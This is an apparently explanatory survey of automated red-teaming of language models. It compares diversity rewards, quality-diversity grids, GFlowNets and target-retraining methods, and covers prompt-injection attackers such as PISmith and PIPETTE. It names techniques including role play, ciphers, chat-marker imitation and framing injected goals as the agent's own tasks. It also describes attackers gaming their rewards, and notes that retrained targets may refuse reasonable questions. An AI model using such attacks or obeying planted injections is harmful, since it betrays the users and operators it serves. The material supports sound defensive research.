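(Closeness counts only for the first attempt, and style only for later ones.) A successful repeat might score 1 for success and 0 for style, nonsense 0 for success and 1 for style, and a fairly good new attack 0.5 on both. Adding the scores gives all three attempts a reward of 1, while multiplying them gives the new attack 0.25 and the others 0.

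The main test was prompt injection against GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers trained on injections in web pages, and the researchers tested them on injections in the output of other tools, with 1,102 new goals and ten attempts at each. The table gives averages over all attempts.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Trained on single attempts | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
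| Trained on series, rewarded for any difference | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Trained on series, rewarded for difference in style | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

All three trained attackers kept nearly all the overall diversity of the untrained one, which suggests that most of the diversity came from the varied goals. Compared with the general reward, the style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowered the success rate from 42% to 35%. The style-rewarded attacker's lead in style diversity over the attacker trained on single attempts is less certain, because the single-attempt attacker's score varied a lot between training runs. But only the attackers trained on series of attempts wrote more varied attacks as their ten attempts went on.

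Many of the goals were harmless, such as getting the target to name the capital of Australia. The results therefore show that the attacker could redirect the target, but not that it could make an agent hand over data.

Beutel and colleagues also tested their method on jailbreaks, where they could compare it with earlier ones. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time, with an overall diversity of 0.02. The curiosity method averaged 69% success and 0.08 diversity, but its success rate varied enormously between runs, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The attacker with the style reward reached 79% success and 0.14 diversity.

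But these successes only mean that a general moderation filter flagged the reply. When the researchers checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on series of attempts. For jailbreaks, the success score was the average of the filter's score and the score on a question specific to the goal, so an attacker could ignore the goal and still earn half the score. Multiplying these two scores as well might have prevented this.

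### NVIDIA's mixed results

In 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA also started from varied goals. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples and ways to disguise the request. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, received a different combination each time. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, such as getting insults or product keys. On new kinds, such as malware, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%, although another version reached 38%.

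Training didn't make the attacks more varied, so the researchers added a diversity reward. They collected attacks from the untrained model and rewarded the attacker for producing different ones, giving this reward the same weight as success. In one run, success fell slightly on familiar kinds of goals but rose on new ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's.

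Padmakumar and colleagues then added the same reward to their best set-up, and training collapsed. The attacker stopped succeeding almost entirely, so this wasn't mode collapse. They couldn't explain the failure and didn't have the computing power to try other weights for the reward.

The weight of the diversity reward is an obvious possible cause. The reward for a success is 0.2 in the appendix that describes these runs, but 1 in the rest of the paper. If 0.2 isn't a misprint, an equally weighted diversity reward could easily have exceeded the reward for success. The fixed comparison set may also have contributed. Because the attacker's own attacks are never added to the set, the same irrelevant text would still count as novel and could keep earning the bonus.

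### Do success and variety rise together?

NVIDIA's more successful trained attackers also wrote more varied attacks. Most other results suggest the opposite. DiveR-CT's diversity falls as its threshold rises, and in Tava's experiments Attack Diversity Retention mostly fell while success rose.

These findings can all be true because the studies made different comparisons. NVIDIA compared finished attackers that had trained against different targets and with different judges. Some had learned better than others, and an attacker that has learned little may have only one or two tricks that work. Zhao and colleagues kept the set-up the same and changed how hard training pushed for success, while Tava followed single attackers over time. NVIDIA's attackers also received new examples and disguises with every prompt, so an attacker that had learned to use them well would gain in both success and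 variety.

A moderate bonus doesn't always lower the success rate. Hong and colleagues saw both variety and success rise when effective instructions were hard to find. In *TROJail* (2025), which trains attackers for longer conversations, adding a diversity reward increased variety and left the success rate about the same. The trade-off between variety and success seems to become serious mainly when an attacker already succeeds often or when the weight on novelty is high.

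### Is an unfamiliar attack realistic?

A novelty bonus rewards attacks that differ from the attacker's earlier ones, whether or not they resemble anything people write. Most texts the attacker has never written are also ones no adversary would write, and many of them are easier to produce than a clever new trick.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned one reward for a correct final answer to a math problem and another for diversity. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random text. When the researchers rewarded diversity only if the response was related to the question, the model switched to random text that looked related. This behavior disappeared when a judge scored the whole response.

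An attacker's judge usually scores the target's reply and not the attack, so padding an attack doesn't lower its score unless the padding makes the attack fail. Beutel and colleagues' attacker made its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text, so their formula rewards shortness. They also argue that real people are more likely to discover short, simple attacks, so rewarding shortness rewards realism too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), on varied writing in general, warns of the same tricks and adds penalties for them.

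A gibberish filter removes only the worst cases. Hong and colleagues penalised gibberish in their chatbot experiments, and most of their attacks were readable. But one published prompt asks a chatbot about the most important thing it has ever done "in the life of a Chinese cook", which a real adversary seems unlikely to write. The curiosity-trained attacker also learned to send Dolly unfinished sentences, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of following instructions. Zheng and colleagues point out that earlier studies didn't remove gibberish before measuring diversity, so some of the variety those studies reported may have been nonsense.

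A bonus can also push an attacker away from realistic attacks. People often use stories to jailbreak models, but once an attacker has written many stories, another one earns only a small bonus.

Still, a novelty bonus can make a set of attacks more like the range that many different adversaries would try, even if it makes some individual attacks stranger. To get this variety without the stranger attacks, a designer could reward novelty only when an attack passes a separate test of realism, just as CoFiBreak rewards it only when an attack succeeds.

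## What do novelty search and diverse sampling offer instead of a bonus?

A novelty bonus adds a score for difference to the score for success, so the designer has to guess how to weight them. Other methods avoid adding the two. Some let an attack compete only with attacks of the same kind, some train the attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward, and some change the target so that old attacks stop working.

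### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed the most extreme version, novelty search, in their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives*. Novelty search is a form of evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, randomly changes some of them, and selects which ones to build on. Most evolutionary searches select the candidates closest to the goal, but novelty search ignores the goal and selects those whose behaviour differs most from anything seen so far.

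Novelty search can reach a goal that a direct search misses. In a maze with a dead end right beside the exit, a search that rewards robots for getting close to the exit gets stuck in the dead end, because leaving it means first moving away from the exit. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end once a few have been there, so it moves on to other corridors.

Unlike the places in a maze, possible texts are unlimited and most of them are nonsense, so pure novelty search over attack wording would collect nonsense. Comparing the target's replies would make more sense, because a thousand meaningless messages that all get the same confused reply would count as one behaviour.

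Quality-diversity search uses the goal again, but compares only solutions with similar features. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features, called the elite. A new solution only has to beat the elite in its own cell, so a strong solution in one cell can't displace a weaker one in another.

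This method needs many trials. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), a later paper that Mouret co-wrote, proposes a way to reduce that number. Elites from different cells often have a lot in common, so a small change to one elite is a good first attempt at filling another cell.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Here is a small version of their grid, with a score in each cell for how likely the target's reply is to be unsafe:

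| | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hacking | 0.6 | 0.2 |

One round has four steps:

1. **Pick.** The program picks a stored attack at random, such as the role-play attack about fraud. It also picks a cell to improve, favouring cells with low scores, such as hacking with misspellings.
2. **Mutate.** A language model rewrites the attack to be about hacking and then rewrites it again to use misspellings. If the result is still worded too much like the original, the program discards it.
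3. **Compare.** The target answers the new attack. A judge model compares this reply with the reply to the attack already in the cell and decides which is more harmful. It votes several times, with the order swapped, because judge models can favour whichever reply comes first.
4. **Replace.** If the new attack wins, it takes over the cell.

The role-play attack about fraud keeps its place throughout. In training that rewards only success, it would gradually have displaced the other three.

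The full grid had ten types of harm and ten styles of attack. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored attacks worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote every attack from scratch and one that only changed attacks within their own cells. An attack that works for one type of harm is evidently a useful starting point for another.

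The grid alone didn't guarantee variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on wording in step 2, the attacks' success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap in their wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had filled many cells with near-copies of a few very effective attacks.

The 92% also depends on counting any unsafe reply as a success. In another test, the researchers wrote 1,000 attacks aimed at 100 specific harmful requests and sampled four replies to each attack. One classifier found 66 successes, covering 41 of the requests, while a second found only 8, covering 7. Rainbow Teaming beat an earlier method on both counts, but getting a model to say something unsafe is much easier than getting it to carry out a particular request.

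Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of the attacks. The success rate of 300 held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The held-out attacks came from the same kind of search on the old model, so they made the retrained model look safer than it was.

### What RainbowPlus changed

Rainbow Teaming throws away every attack that loses a comparison, even a good one. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps all the attacks that score above a threshold, so a cell can hold any number of them. It also scores each attack separately instead of comparing attacks in pairs, so it can evaluate many at once.

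Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 attacks, while Rainbow Teaming ended with its usual 100. To make the comparison fairer, Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus with only the best attack in each cell. On one set of questions, 95.6% of those attacks worked, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus was faster against two of the four targets and slower against the other two.

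Despite the hundredfold increase in attacks, both methods scored about the same on a diversity measure based on shared words. The gap in success rates may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Dang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite attacks, while Samvelyan and colleagues had used one with 70 billion. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests, Rainbow Teaming succeeded only 2.8% of the time, far below any result in the original paper. RainbowPlus may mainly be better at getting results from a small rewriting model, because it makes 20 attempts per round and keeps whatever works.

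### A grid of strategies

Mitra's *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (June 2026) dropped the type of harm and built its grid entirely from features of the attack. The grid had 216 cells, combining six strategies, such as role play and claimed authority, with six text encodings, including plain text, and six length ranges. The search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 attacks against each of four models.

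The models had different weak spots. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with hypothetical scenarios written in a simple cipher but refused direct requests and role play. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with direct requests in the same cipher but refused prompts that claimed authority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous reply. Its replies all scored about the same, so the search had no stronger attacks to build on. A map like this is more useful to a safety team than a single success rate because it shows which combinations to fix.

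The evidence behind the map is weak, though. Mitra's judge detected refusals by matching typical phrases, and it was wrong about roughly 12% of 50 sampled replies. Every attack used the same placeholder for an unspecified harmful request, so a reply counted as a success may have contained nothing dangerous. The search also filled only 36 of the 216 cells. An empty cell doesn't show that the model is safe there, because the search may never have produced an attack of that kind.

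This problem may not have needed evolution. Six strategies and six encodings make 36 pairs, so 900 attacks would be enough to try every pair 25 times. Evolution is more useful when the wording within a cell matters a lot, as it does in Rainbow Teaming.

### The grid is a threat model

Someone has to choose the grid's rows and columns, and that choice reflects the kinds of attack the developer expects, so the grid is an implicit threat model.

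A grid-based search can produce attacks that nobody would make. A ten-by-ten grid has one cell for each combination of harm type and attack style, whether thousands of people use that combination or no one does. If misspelling makes no sense for some type of harm, the search will still use queries to try to fill that cell, and the developer may then train the target on the result.

The more serious problem is that the grid can leave out important kinds of attack. GPT-Red learned to write text that looks like the target's own reasoning, and a grid made before anyone had thought of that trick would not have included it. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed, predefined categories as a limitation and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically.

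In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much a grid can miss. They trained a small target model to refuse Rainbow Teaming's attacks, after which Rainbow Teaming succeeded only 1.8% of the time. Their own attacker, which uses no grid, still succeeded 83% of the time. They attribute the gap to Rainbow Teaming being unable to leave its predefined grid. A developer who had tested the retrained model only with Rainbow Teaming would have thought it almost safe.

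Labels can be wrong as well. Rainbow Teaming assigns each attack to a cell before generating it and doesn't check afterwards that the attack belongs there. One of Mitra's strategies is called "multi-turn", but each attack is a single message made to look like part of a longer conversation. A full row in the grid can therefore give false confidence that the developer has tested that kind of attack.

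Grids are still useful despite these problems. A developer who wants tests to follow observed attacks could take the rows from Unit 42's cases. Colleagues can also criticise an explicit list of expected attacks more easily than a weight on an embedding distance.

### Species instead of cells

A search can also form its own groups. In speciation, the program puts similar attacks into the same "species" and uses these groups to choose which attacks to combine or change next. The designer doesn't have to list the kinds of attack in advance, but still has to define what counts as similar.

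Shelar and Desell's *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026) tested how much that decision matters. They measured similarity either by embedding distance or with a model that predicts whether one text implies the other. They also used two rules for grouping attacks. One adds a new attack to a group if it is close enough to the group's most successful member. The other adds it if it is close to any well-connected member, so a group can gradually come to include attacks that have little in common.

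Each version ran ten times, with 2,000 attacks per run, against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the replies for illicit content.

| Grouping | Similarity | Score of the best 50 attacks (median) | Species at the end (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | – |
| Around a leader | Embedding | 0.69 | 89 |
| Around a leader | Implication | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| By chain | Embedding | 0.80 | 55 |
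| By chain | Implication | 0.80 | 2 |

Chains look better than leaders, but results varied so much between runs that the advantage could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings, and just below zero to 0.32 with implication.

The number of species is a poor guide to how good or how varied the attacks are. The version with two species scored as well as any other. The best 50 attacks became more alike over time in all five versions, and having more species didn't reliably prevent this.

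Among attacks scoring above 0.9, chains with embeddings produced 21 species on 20 topics. Chains with implication produced 70 attacks outside any species, on only seven topics, and 34 of those attacks descended from one starting prompt about attacking databases. Both versions had the same median score, but a developer would learn much more from the version with embeddings because its attacks covered more topics.

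### Sampling in proportion to reward

Grid and species methods both edit stored attacks. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train the attacker itself. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, they aim to make the attacker write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward.

If three attacks have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, an attacker that samples in proportion to reward should use them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. An attacker that only maximises its reward would use the first one every time.

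Training usually minimises this quantity for each attack:

(ln Z + ln p − ln R)²

R is the attack's reward, p is the probability that the attacker writes it, and Z is the total reward of all possible attacks. If the attacker writes the second attack only 10% of the time, the part in brackets is ln(1.6 × 0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.32, and training makes the attack more common. At 37.5%, the part in brackets is zero and the attack's probability equals its share of the total reward.

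Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the program has to estimate that sum, Z, during training. If its estimate is twice the true value, every attack seems twice as common as it should be, and training makes good and bad attacks alike less likely. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by comparing attacks in pairs. If two attacks have rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the first should be 0.8 / 0.6 times as likely as the second, whatever Z is.

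Proportional sampling assigns shares to individual texts rather than techniques, a limitation that isn't apparent in the three-attack example. If one technique has 100 working versions with a reward of 0.8 each and another has 10 with a reward of 0.6 each, their total rewards are 80 and 6, so the attacker uses the first technique 93% of the time.

Gibberish makes this much worse. Kwon and colleagues say that safety classifiers often give it a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and that there is far more of it than sensible text. When they trained attackers on the classifier's score alone, the attackers found no successful attacks. Most GFlowNet attackers therefore multiply the reward by the probability that the starting model would write the text.

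The designer of a GFlowNet still has to trade success against variety by choosing how strongly to favour high rewards. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) raises the success score to the power of 1/β. At a β of 1, the three attacks keep their shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. At 0.1, the shares become 94.7%, 5.3% and almost nothing, which is close to always choosing the highest-scoring attack.

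In theory, GFlowNet training has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose exact optimum also spreads probability across attacks according to their rewards. In practice, GFlowNet training can reuse stored attacks, so the attacker can train repeatedly on a rare success that ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to lose.

### What GFlowNet attackers achieved

Lee and colleagues added a second stage called smoothing. They stored the successful, natural-sounding attacks found during GFlowNet training, then trained the original model to imitate them all equally. This removes the attacker's preference for the highest-scoring attacks and makes the choice of β matter much less.

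They trained attackers against Google's Gemma 2B and then tried the attacks on ten other models. The training times come from a separate run against Llama 2.

| Attacker | Success on Gemma 2B | Success on the other ten models | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one | 127 hours |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 103 hours |
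| GFlowNet | 12% | 4% to 44% | 42 hours |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85% | 23% to 77% | 44 hours |

The plain attacker found essentially one prompt, which worked on Gemma and almost nowhere else. The attacker with the bonus wrote varied prompts that never worked. GFlowNet training alone didn't do well either, probably because successes are rare against a target with safety training. It mainly helped by collecting attacks for the second stage.

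*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, August 2026) repeated this recipe with newer models, in English and Turkish. The attacker was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the target was the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Training on example attacks alone gave the attacker a success rate of 8%. Adding the GFlowNet and smoothing stages raised it to 79% and made the attacks more varied, lowering their average similarity from 0.62 to 0.54.

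The Turkish attacks worked better than the English ones on the target used in training, but were less varied. Against the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the English attacks still worked well and the Turkish ones did much worse. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this to the Turkish attacks' lack of variety. That is plausible, but the larger model may instead be safer in Turkish than the smaller one, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

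Most of the published examples from GFlowNet attackers are plain requests for something harmful, with no trick to get past a refusal. The examples differ mostly in what the attacker asks for, and Lee and colleagues leave jailbreaking techniques to future work. These results are therefore better evidence about covering many kinds of harm than about finding new techniques.

### Making old attacks stop working

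*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) found that GFlowNet attackers still collapse into similar attacks, which embedding distance can fail to detect. In one example, three attacks were differently worded requests for ways to find out where somebody lives.

One solution is to retrain the target between rounds. The attacker trains for a while, and the program stores its successful attacks. The target then learns to refuse everything stored so far. Before the next round, the program resets the attacker to its starting state so that it doesn't carry over behavior from the previous one.

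The three attacks from earlier show the effect. Suppose that each round of retraining cuts the reward of the most common attack to 0.02 and leaves the others alone:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in round 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Share in round 2 | 2% | 73% | 24% |
| Share in round 3 | 8% | 8% | 83% |

The third attack, which an ordinary attacker would rarely use, becomes the main one by round 3. The attacker can be narrow in each round because the variety comes from pooling attacks from all rounds. This may be why retraining the target helps here but only delayed the narrowing in Tava's experiments, which kept the same attacker across rounds.

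Yun and colleagues tested Active Attacks against an ordinary GFlowNet attacker by training one target to resist each attacker, then testing it with the other attacker's prompts. The target trained on GFlowNet attacks gave harmful replies to 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts, while the target trained on Active Attacks gave harmful replies to 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts. They describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attackers on different targets, so they aren't a before-and-after comparison. The results do show that Active Attacks found nearly everything the ordinary attacker found and much more.

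The retraining added 1 hour and 18 minutes to 22 and a half hours, or about 6%. Variety stopped increasing after five rounds. The same idea also improved attackers trained with plain reinforcement learning and those trained with a novelty bonus, so a developer can use it alongside a bonus.

The method depends on what the target learns to refuse. One of the published attacks is a reasonable question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race. A target could learn to refuse all such questions, and that would still push the attacker to new topics. Yun and colleagues checked that the retrained target kept its scores on six general tests, but those tests don't measure needless refusals.

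### Penalising earlier attackers

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, leave the target alone and change the reward between rounds. They train a series of attackers, which they call investigators, and penalise each new one for writing prompts that the earlier ones would probably have written. They show that this amounts to a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation, a method from 1956 that solves a hard problem as a series of simpler ones. From the second round on, the reward is

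ln(probability that the target gives the wanted reply) − λ · ln(probability that earlier attackers write this prompt)

With λ at 0.5, as in one of the experiments, a prompt that the earlier attackers would write once in 100 tries gets a bonus of 2.3, and one they would write once in a million tries gets 6.9. Nonsense would get an even larger bonus, so training also keeps prompts close to natural text.

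This is a kind of novelty bonus, but it compares each new attack with what earlier attackers were likely to write, rather than with a list of old attacks. A paraphrase that an earlier attacker would readily have written earns little reward, even if that attacker never wrote it. In one experiment, the first attacker mostly asked the target to repeat the wanted text. That stopped earning reward in the second round, and later attackers used other approaches, such as writing an opening that the text would naturally continue.

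The table shows results for 50 harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An attack counted as a success if at least one of 25 prompts worked. Entropy measures how spread out an attacker's choices are.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42% | 0.33 |
| Round 1 | 98% | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Round 3 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | 86% | 0.55 |
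| All rounds together | 98% | 2.08 |

As with Active Attacks, the variety comes from combining attackers, since each one's attacks are not very varied. Pooling the attackers also helped in a test of getting the target to state common misconceptions. Each round alone succeeded on about 84% of the questions and three rounds together on 93%, although the pooled attackers had 75 prompts per question instead of 25.

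The penalty works badly if an earlier attacker has collapsed so far that it gives almost all its probability to a few exact texts, because a slightly different wording can then escape the penalty. Li and colleagues therefore based the penalty on a version of the attacker from early in each round, which used much the same strategy but expressed it in more ways.

### Cost, stability and control

Kwon and colleagues compared several of these methods by having each attacker produce 1,024 attacks on a small Qwen model and counting how many clearly different attacks succeeded.

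| Attacker | Attack success rate | Different successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The bonus does badly again, but the comparison isn't quite fair to bonuses. Lee, Yun and Kwon all tested the original curiosity method or something close to it, rather than DiveR-CT, whose adjustable weight on success addresses this kind of failure.

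Much of Stable-GFlowNet's lead also comes from a better way of excluding gibberish. The usual method multiplies the reward by the starting model's probability for the whole text, which keeps the attacker close to what that model would have written. Kwon and colleagues look only at the least likely words and give the attack no reward if those are too improbable. With this change, an ordinary GFlowNet found 67 different attacks instead of 14. Comparing attacks in pairs raised the number to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards raised it to 121. The same filter might also improve methods that use a bonus.

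The methods differ more clearly in what they ask of a developer:

| Method | Cost | Stability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | One training run, plus more to find good weights | Success can fall to zero | Weights on success and difference |
| Grid search | No training, but several model calls for every attempt | A cell changes only when a new attack wins | Every kind of attack has a name |
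| Speciation | 18 to 22 hours for 2,000 attempts in Shelar and Desell's study | Groups can merge unrelated attacks | How similarity is measured |
| GFlowNet | Less than half the time of a bonus in Lee's test | Sensitive to β and to errors in Z | How strongly to favour high rewards |
| Active Attacks | About 6% more than a GFlowNet | Resets stop old habits from building up | What the target learns to refuse, and how often |
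| Frank-Wolfe | A full training run for every round | Too much training in a round can ruin an attacker | The penalty on earlier attackers |

Grid search gives the most control and is the only one of these methods that can guarantee an attempt at a particular kind of attack, so it suits a developer who already knows what to worry about. Periodic retraining looks like the best choice for finding kinds of attack that nobody listed, because it adds little overhead and works with several kinds of attacker. A developer could run both, then consider adding a row or column to the grid whenever retraining finds a successful attack that doesn't fit any existing cell.

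None of these experiments tested planted prompt injections. That matters most for Active Attacks, because its target only had to learn to refuse. An agent that reads a web page containing a planted instruction has to ignore the instruction and still finish the user's task, which is harder to teach in a short round of retraining.

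## Does rewarding new techniques make the defended model stronger?

Developers usually train a target model on the attacks their attacker has found. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes using its own attacker this way and cites GPT-Red's role in training GPT-5.6 as support. A larger number of successful attacks ought to provide better training data, unless most of them repeat one technique, in which case the target may learn little more from a thousand attacks than from ten.

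*PIPETTE* (November 2026), by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, tests the assumption on prompt injections. The team also developed an attacker that earns extra reward for new techniques and a new way to train the target on the results.

### More successes, weaker defence

The team first compared two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train with GRPO. Each attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which acted as agents in 560 simulated tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task paired a user's request with an action the injection tried to make the agent take. The team kept every injection that worked and trained a fresh copy of the target on each collection.

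They trained the agent in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and gets a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

The trained agents then faced three attacks they hadn't seen, on tasks from another test set, AgentDojo. One was ChatInject, a fixed set of injections that imitate the markers between the parts of a chat. The others, TAP and a genetic search, have a model rewrite an injection up to about 250 times, using the results of earlier tries. Each attack's success rate is the share of 40 tasks on which it worked, and the "worst case" is the highest of the three rates.

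| Target | Attacker | Training tasks broken at least once | Attacks collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

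PISmith broke more tasks on both models, but its attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The others are 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and, in PISmith's favour, 5 against 6. Even for the largest gap, treating the results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 41 percentage points. Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired comparison might give a narrower interval. The experiment is decent evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make the defence worse.

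The 40 tasks aren't a random sample either. To save computing time, the team chose ten from each of AgentDojo's four areas (banking, Slack, travel and office work), using only tasks on which a simple fixed attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. They preferred cases where the agent had also finished the user's task. The results are therefore a stress test of known weak spots. The 40 tasks also contain only 17 different injected goals, and all ten Slack tasks share one.

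The largest gap may have causes other than repetition. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks completed slightly more ordinary tasks (59 of 97, compared with 53), and an agent that completes fewer tasks may also carry out fewer injections. PISmith's attacks may also have been too strong to learn from. If the agent fails every attempt in a group, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce, whereas fine-tuning still shows the agent the right actions. That would fit the results on Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's collection did worse only with reinforcement learning.

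### How changes of wording pass for variety

PISmith encourages variety with an entropy bonus on the attacker's choice of words. Yin and colleagues derived this bonus by splitting the KL penalty in two and retaining only the part that keeps the attacker's choices random. They dropped the part that pulls the attacker towards the starting model, which has little knowledge of how to attack.

The entropy bonus is mainly meant to help the attacker find its first successes. Its weight falls from 0.01 when every attack fails to 0.001 once half of them succeed. PISmith also makes rare successes count more in training. If 1 attempt in 15 works, its advantage is multiplied by about 4.5. On a model hardened against injections, plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of attempts. Adding the entropy bonus alone raised this to 57%, and adding both changes raised it to 87%.

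These changes make PISmith a strong attacker, but neither rewards it for finding a second technique once the first one works. The extra weight on rare successes may even speed up repetition, because it pushes the attacker hard towards whatever worked first. Bullwinkel and colleagues found with their own entropy bonus that an attacker can vary its wording widely while using the same technique every time.

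RL-Hammer may not have had a diversity reward in the comparison. The *PIPETTE* team describes it as having diversity rewards, but Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, tried those only in a separate experiment. Their main recipe has no KL penalty and no diversity reward. It trains the attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, so that tricks learned on the first can carry over to the second. The *PIPETTE* team ran the released code and doesn't mention switching on a diversity reward.

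Without a reward for new techniques, RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern for every goal. In one run it put nearly the same polite sentences before and after each goal, and Wen and colleagues note that an adversary could reuse these as a template without the attacker model. But separate training runs settled on different patterns, so pooling several runs would be a simple way to get some variety.

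Wen and colleagues then added diversity rewards, using several measures of how similar two attacks are. Lower figures in the middle three columns mean more variety.

| Diversity reward | Shared wording | Embedding similarity | Pairs a model judged to use the same strategy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 96% | 100% |
| For different wording | 0.02 | 0.72 | 63% | 100% |
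| For distance between embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1% | 99% |
| For a judge's verdict of "different" | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0% | 98% |

Each reward greatly improved the measure it was based on, with almost no loss of attack success. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy. The attacker rewarded for different wording changed capital letters and swapped words. The one rewarded for embedding distance put a random, irrelevant question in front of the same core instruction.

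The most worrying results in the table come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was told to decide whether two attacks relied on different strategies. The irrelevant questions fooled it almost every time, and it never answered "same" for pairs of bare goals, which contain no attack strategy. Asking a model directly about strategy is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of cheating.

### Paying for a new technique

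PIPETTE's attacker earns its extra reward for techniques that earlier attacks don't explain. The scoring has four steps, which the team adapted from research on jailbreaks:

1. **Describe.** A small language model reads a successful attack and lists the techniques in it. For each one it gives a short name, the words that carry it out, and an explanation of how they redirect the agent. The explanation leaves out the particular task, so an attack on a bank account and one on an inbox can have the same explanation.
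2. **Build a dictionary.** An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, and an algorithm looks for 32 shared components that can reconstruct them. A language model then gives each component a name and a description.
3. **Compare.** For a new attack, the program finds the components that best reconstruct its explanations. A larger language model reads the top five and rates how fully they account for the attack. The program converts the rating to a score from 0 to 1.
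4. **Pay.** The attacker earns a coverage reward of success × (1 − score).

Components in the published examples include pretending that the user's task is already finished and presenting the injected goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

The second step, called sparse dictionary learning, treats each explanation x as a weighted mixture of the components d:

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₂d₃₂

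The algorithm chooses components and weights to minimize the error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each explanation uses only a few components. This suits injections because one attack can combine several techniques, and a method that put each attack in a single category would miss the combination.

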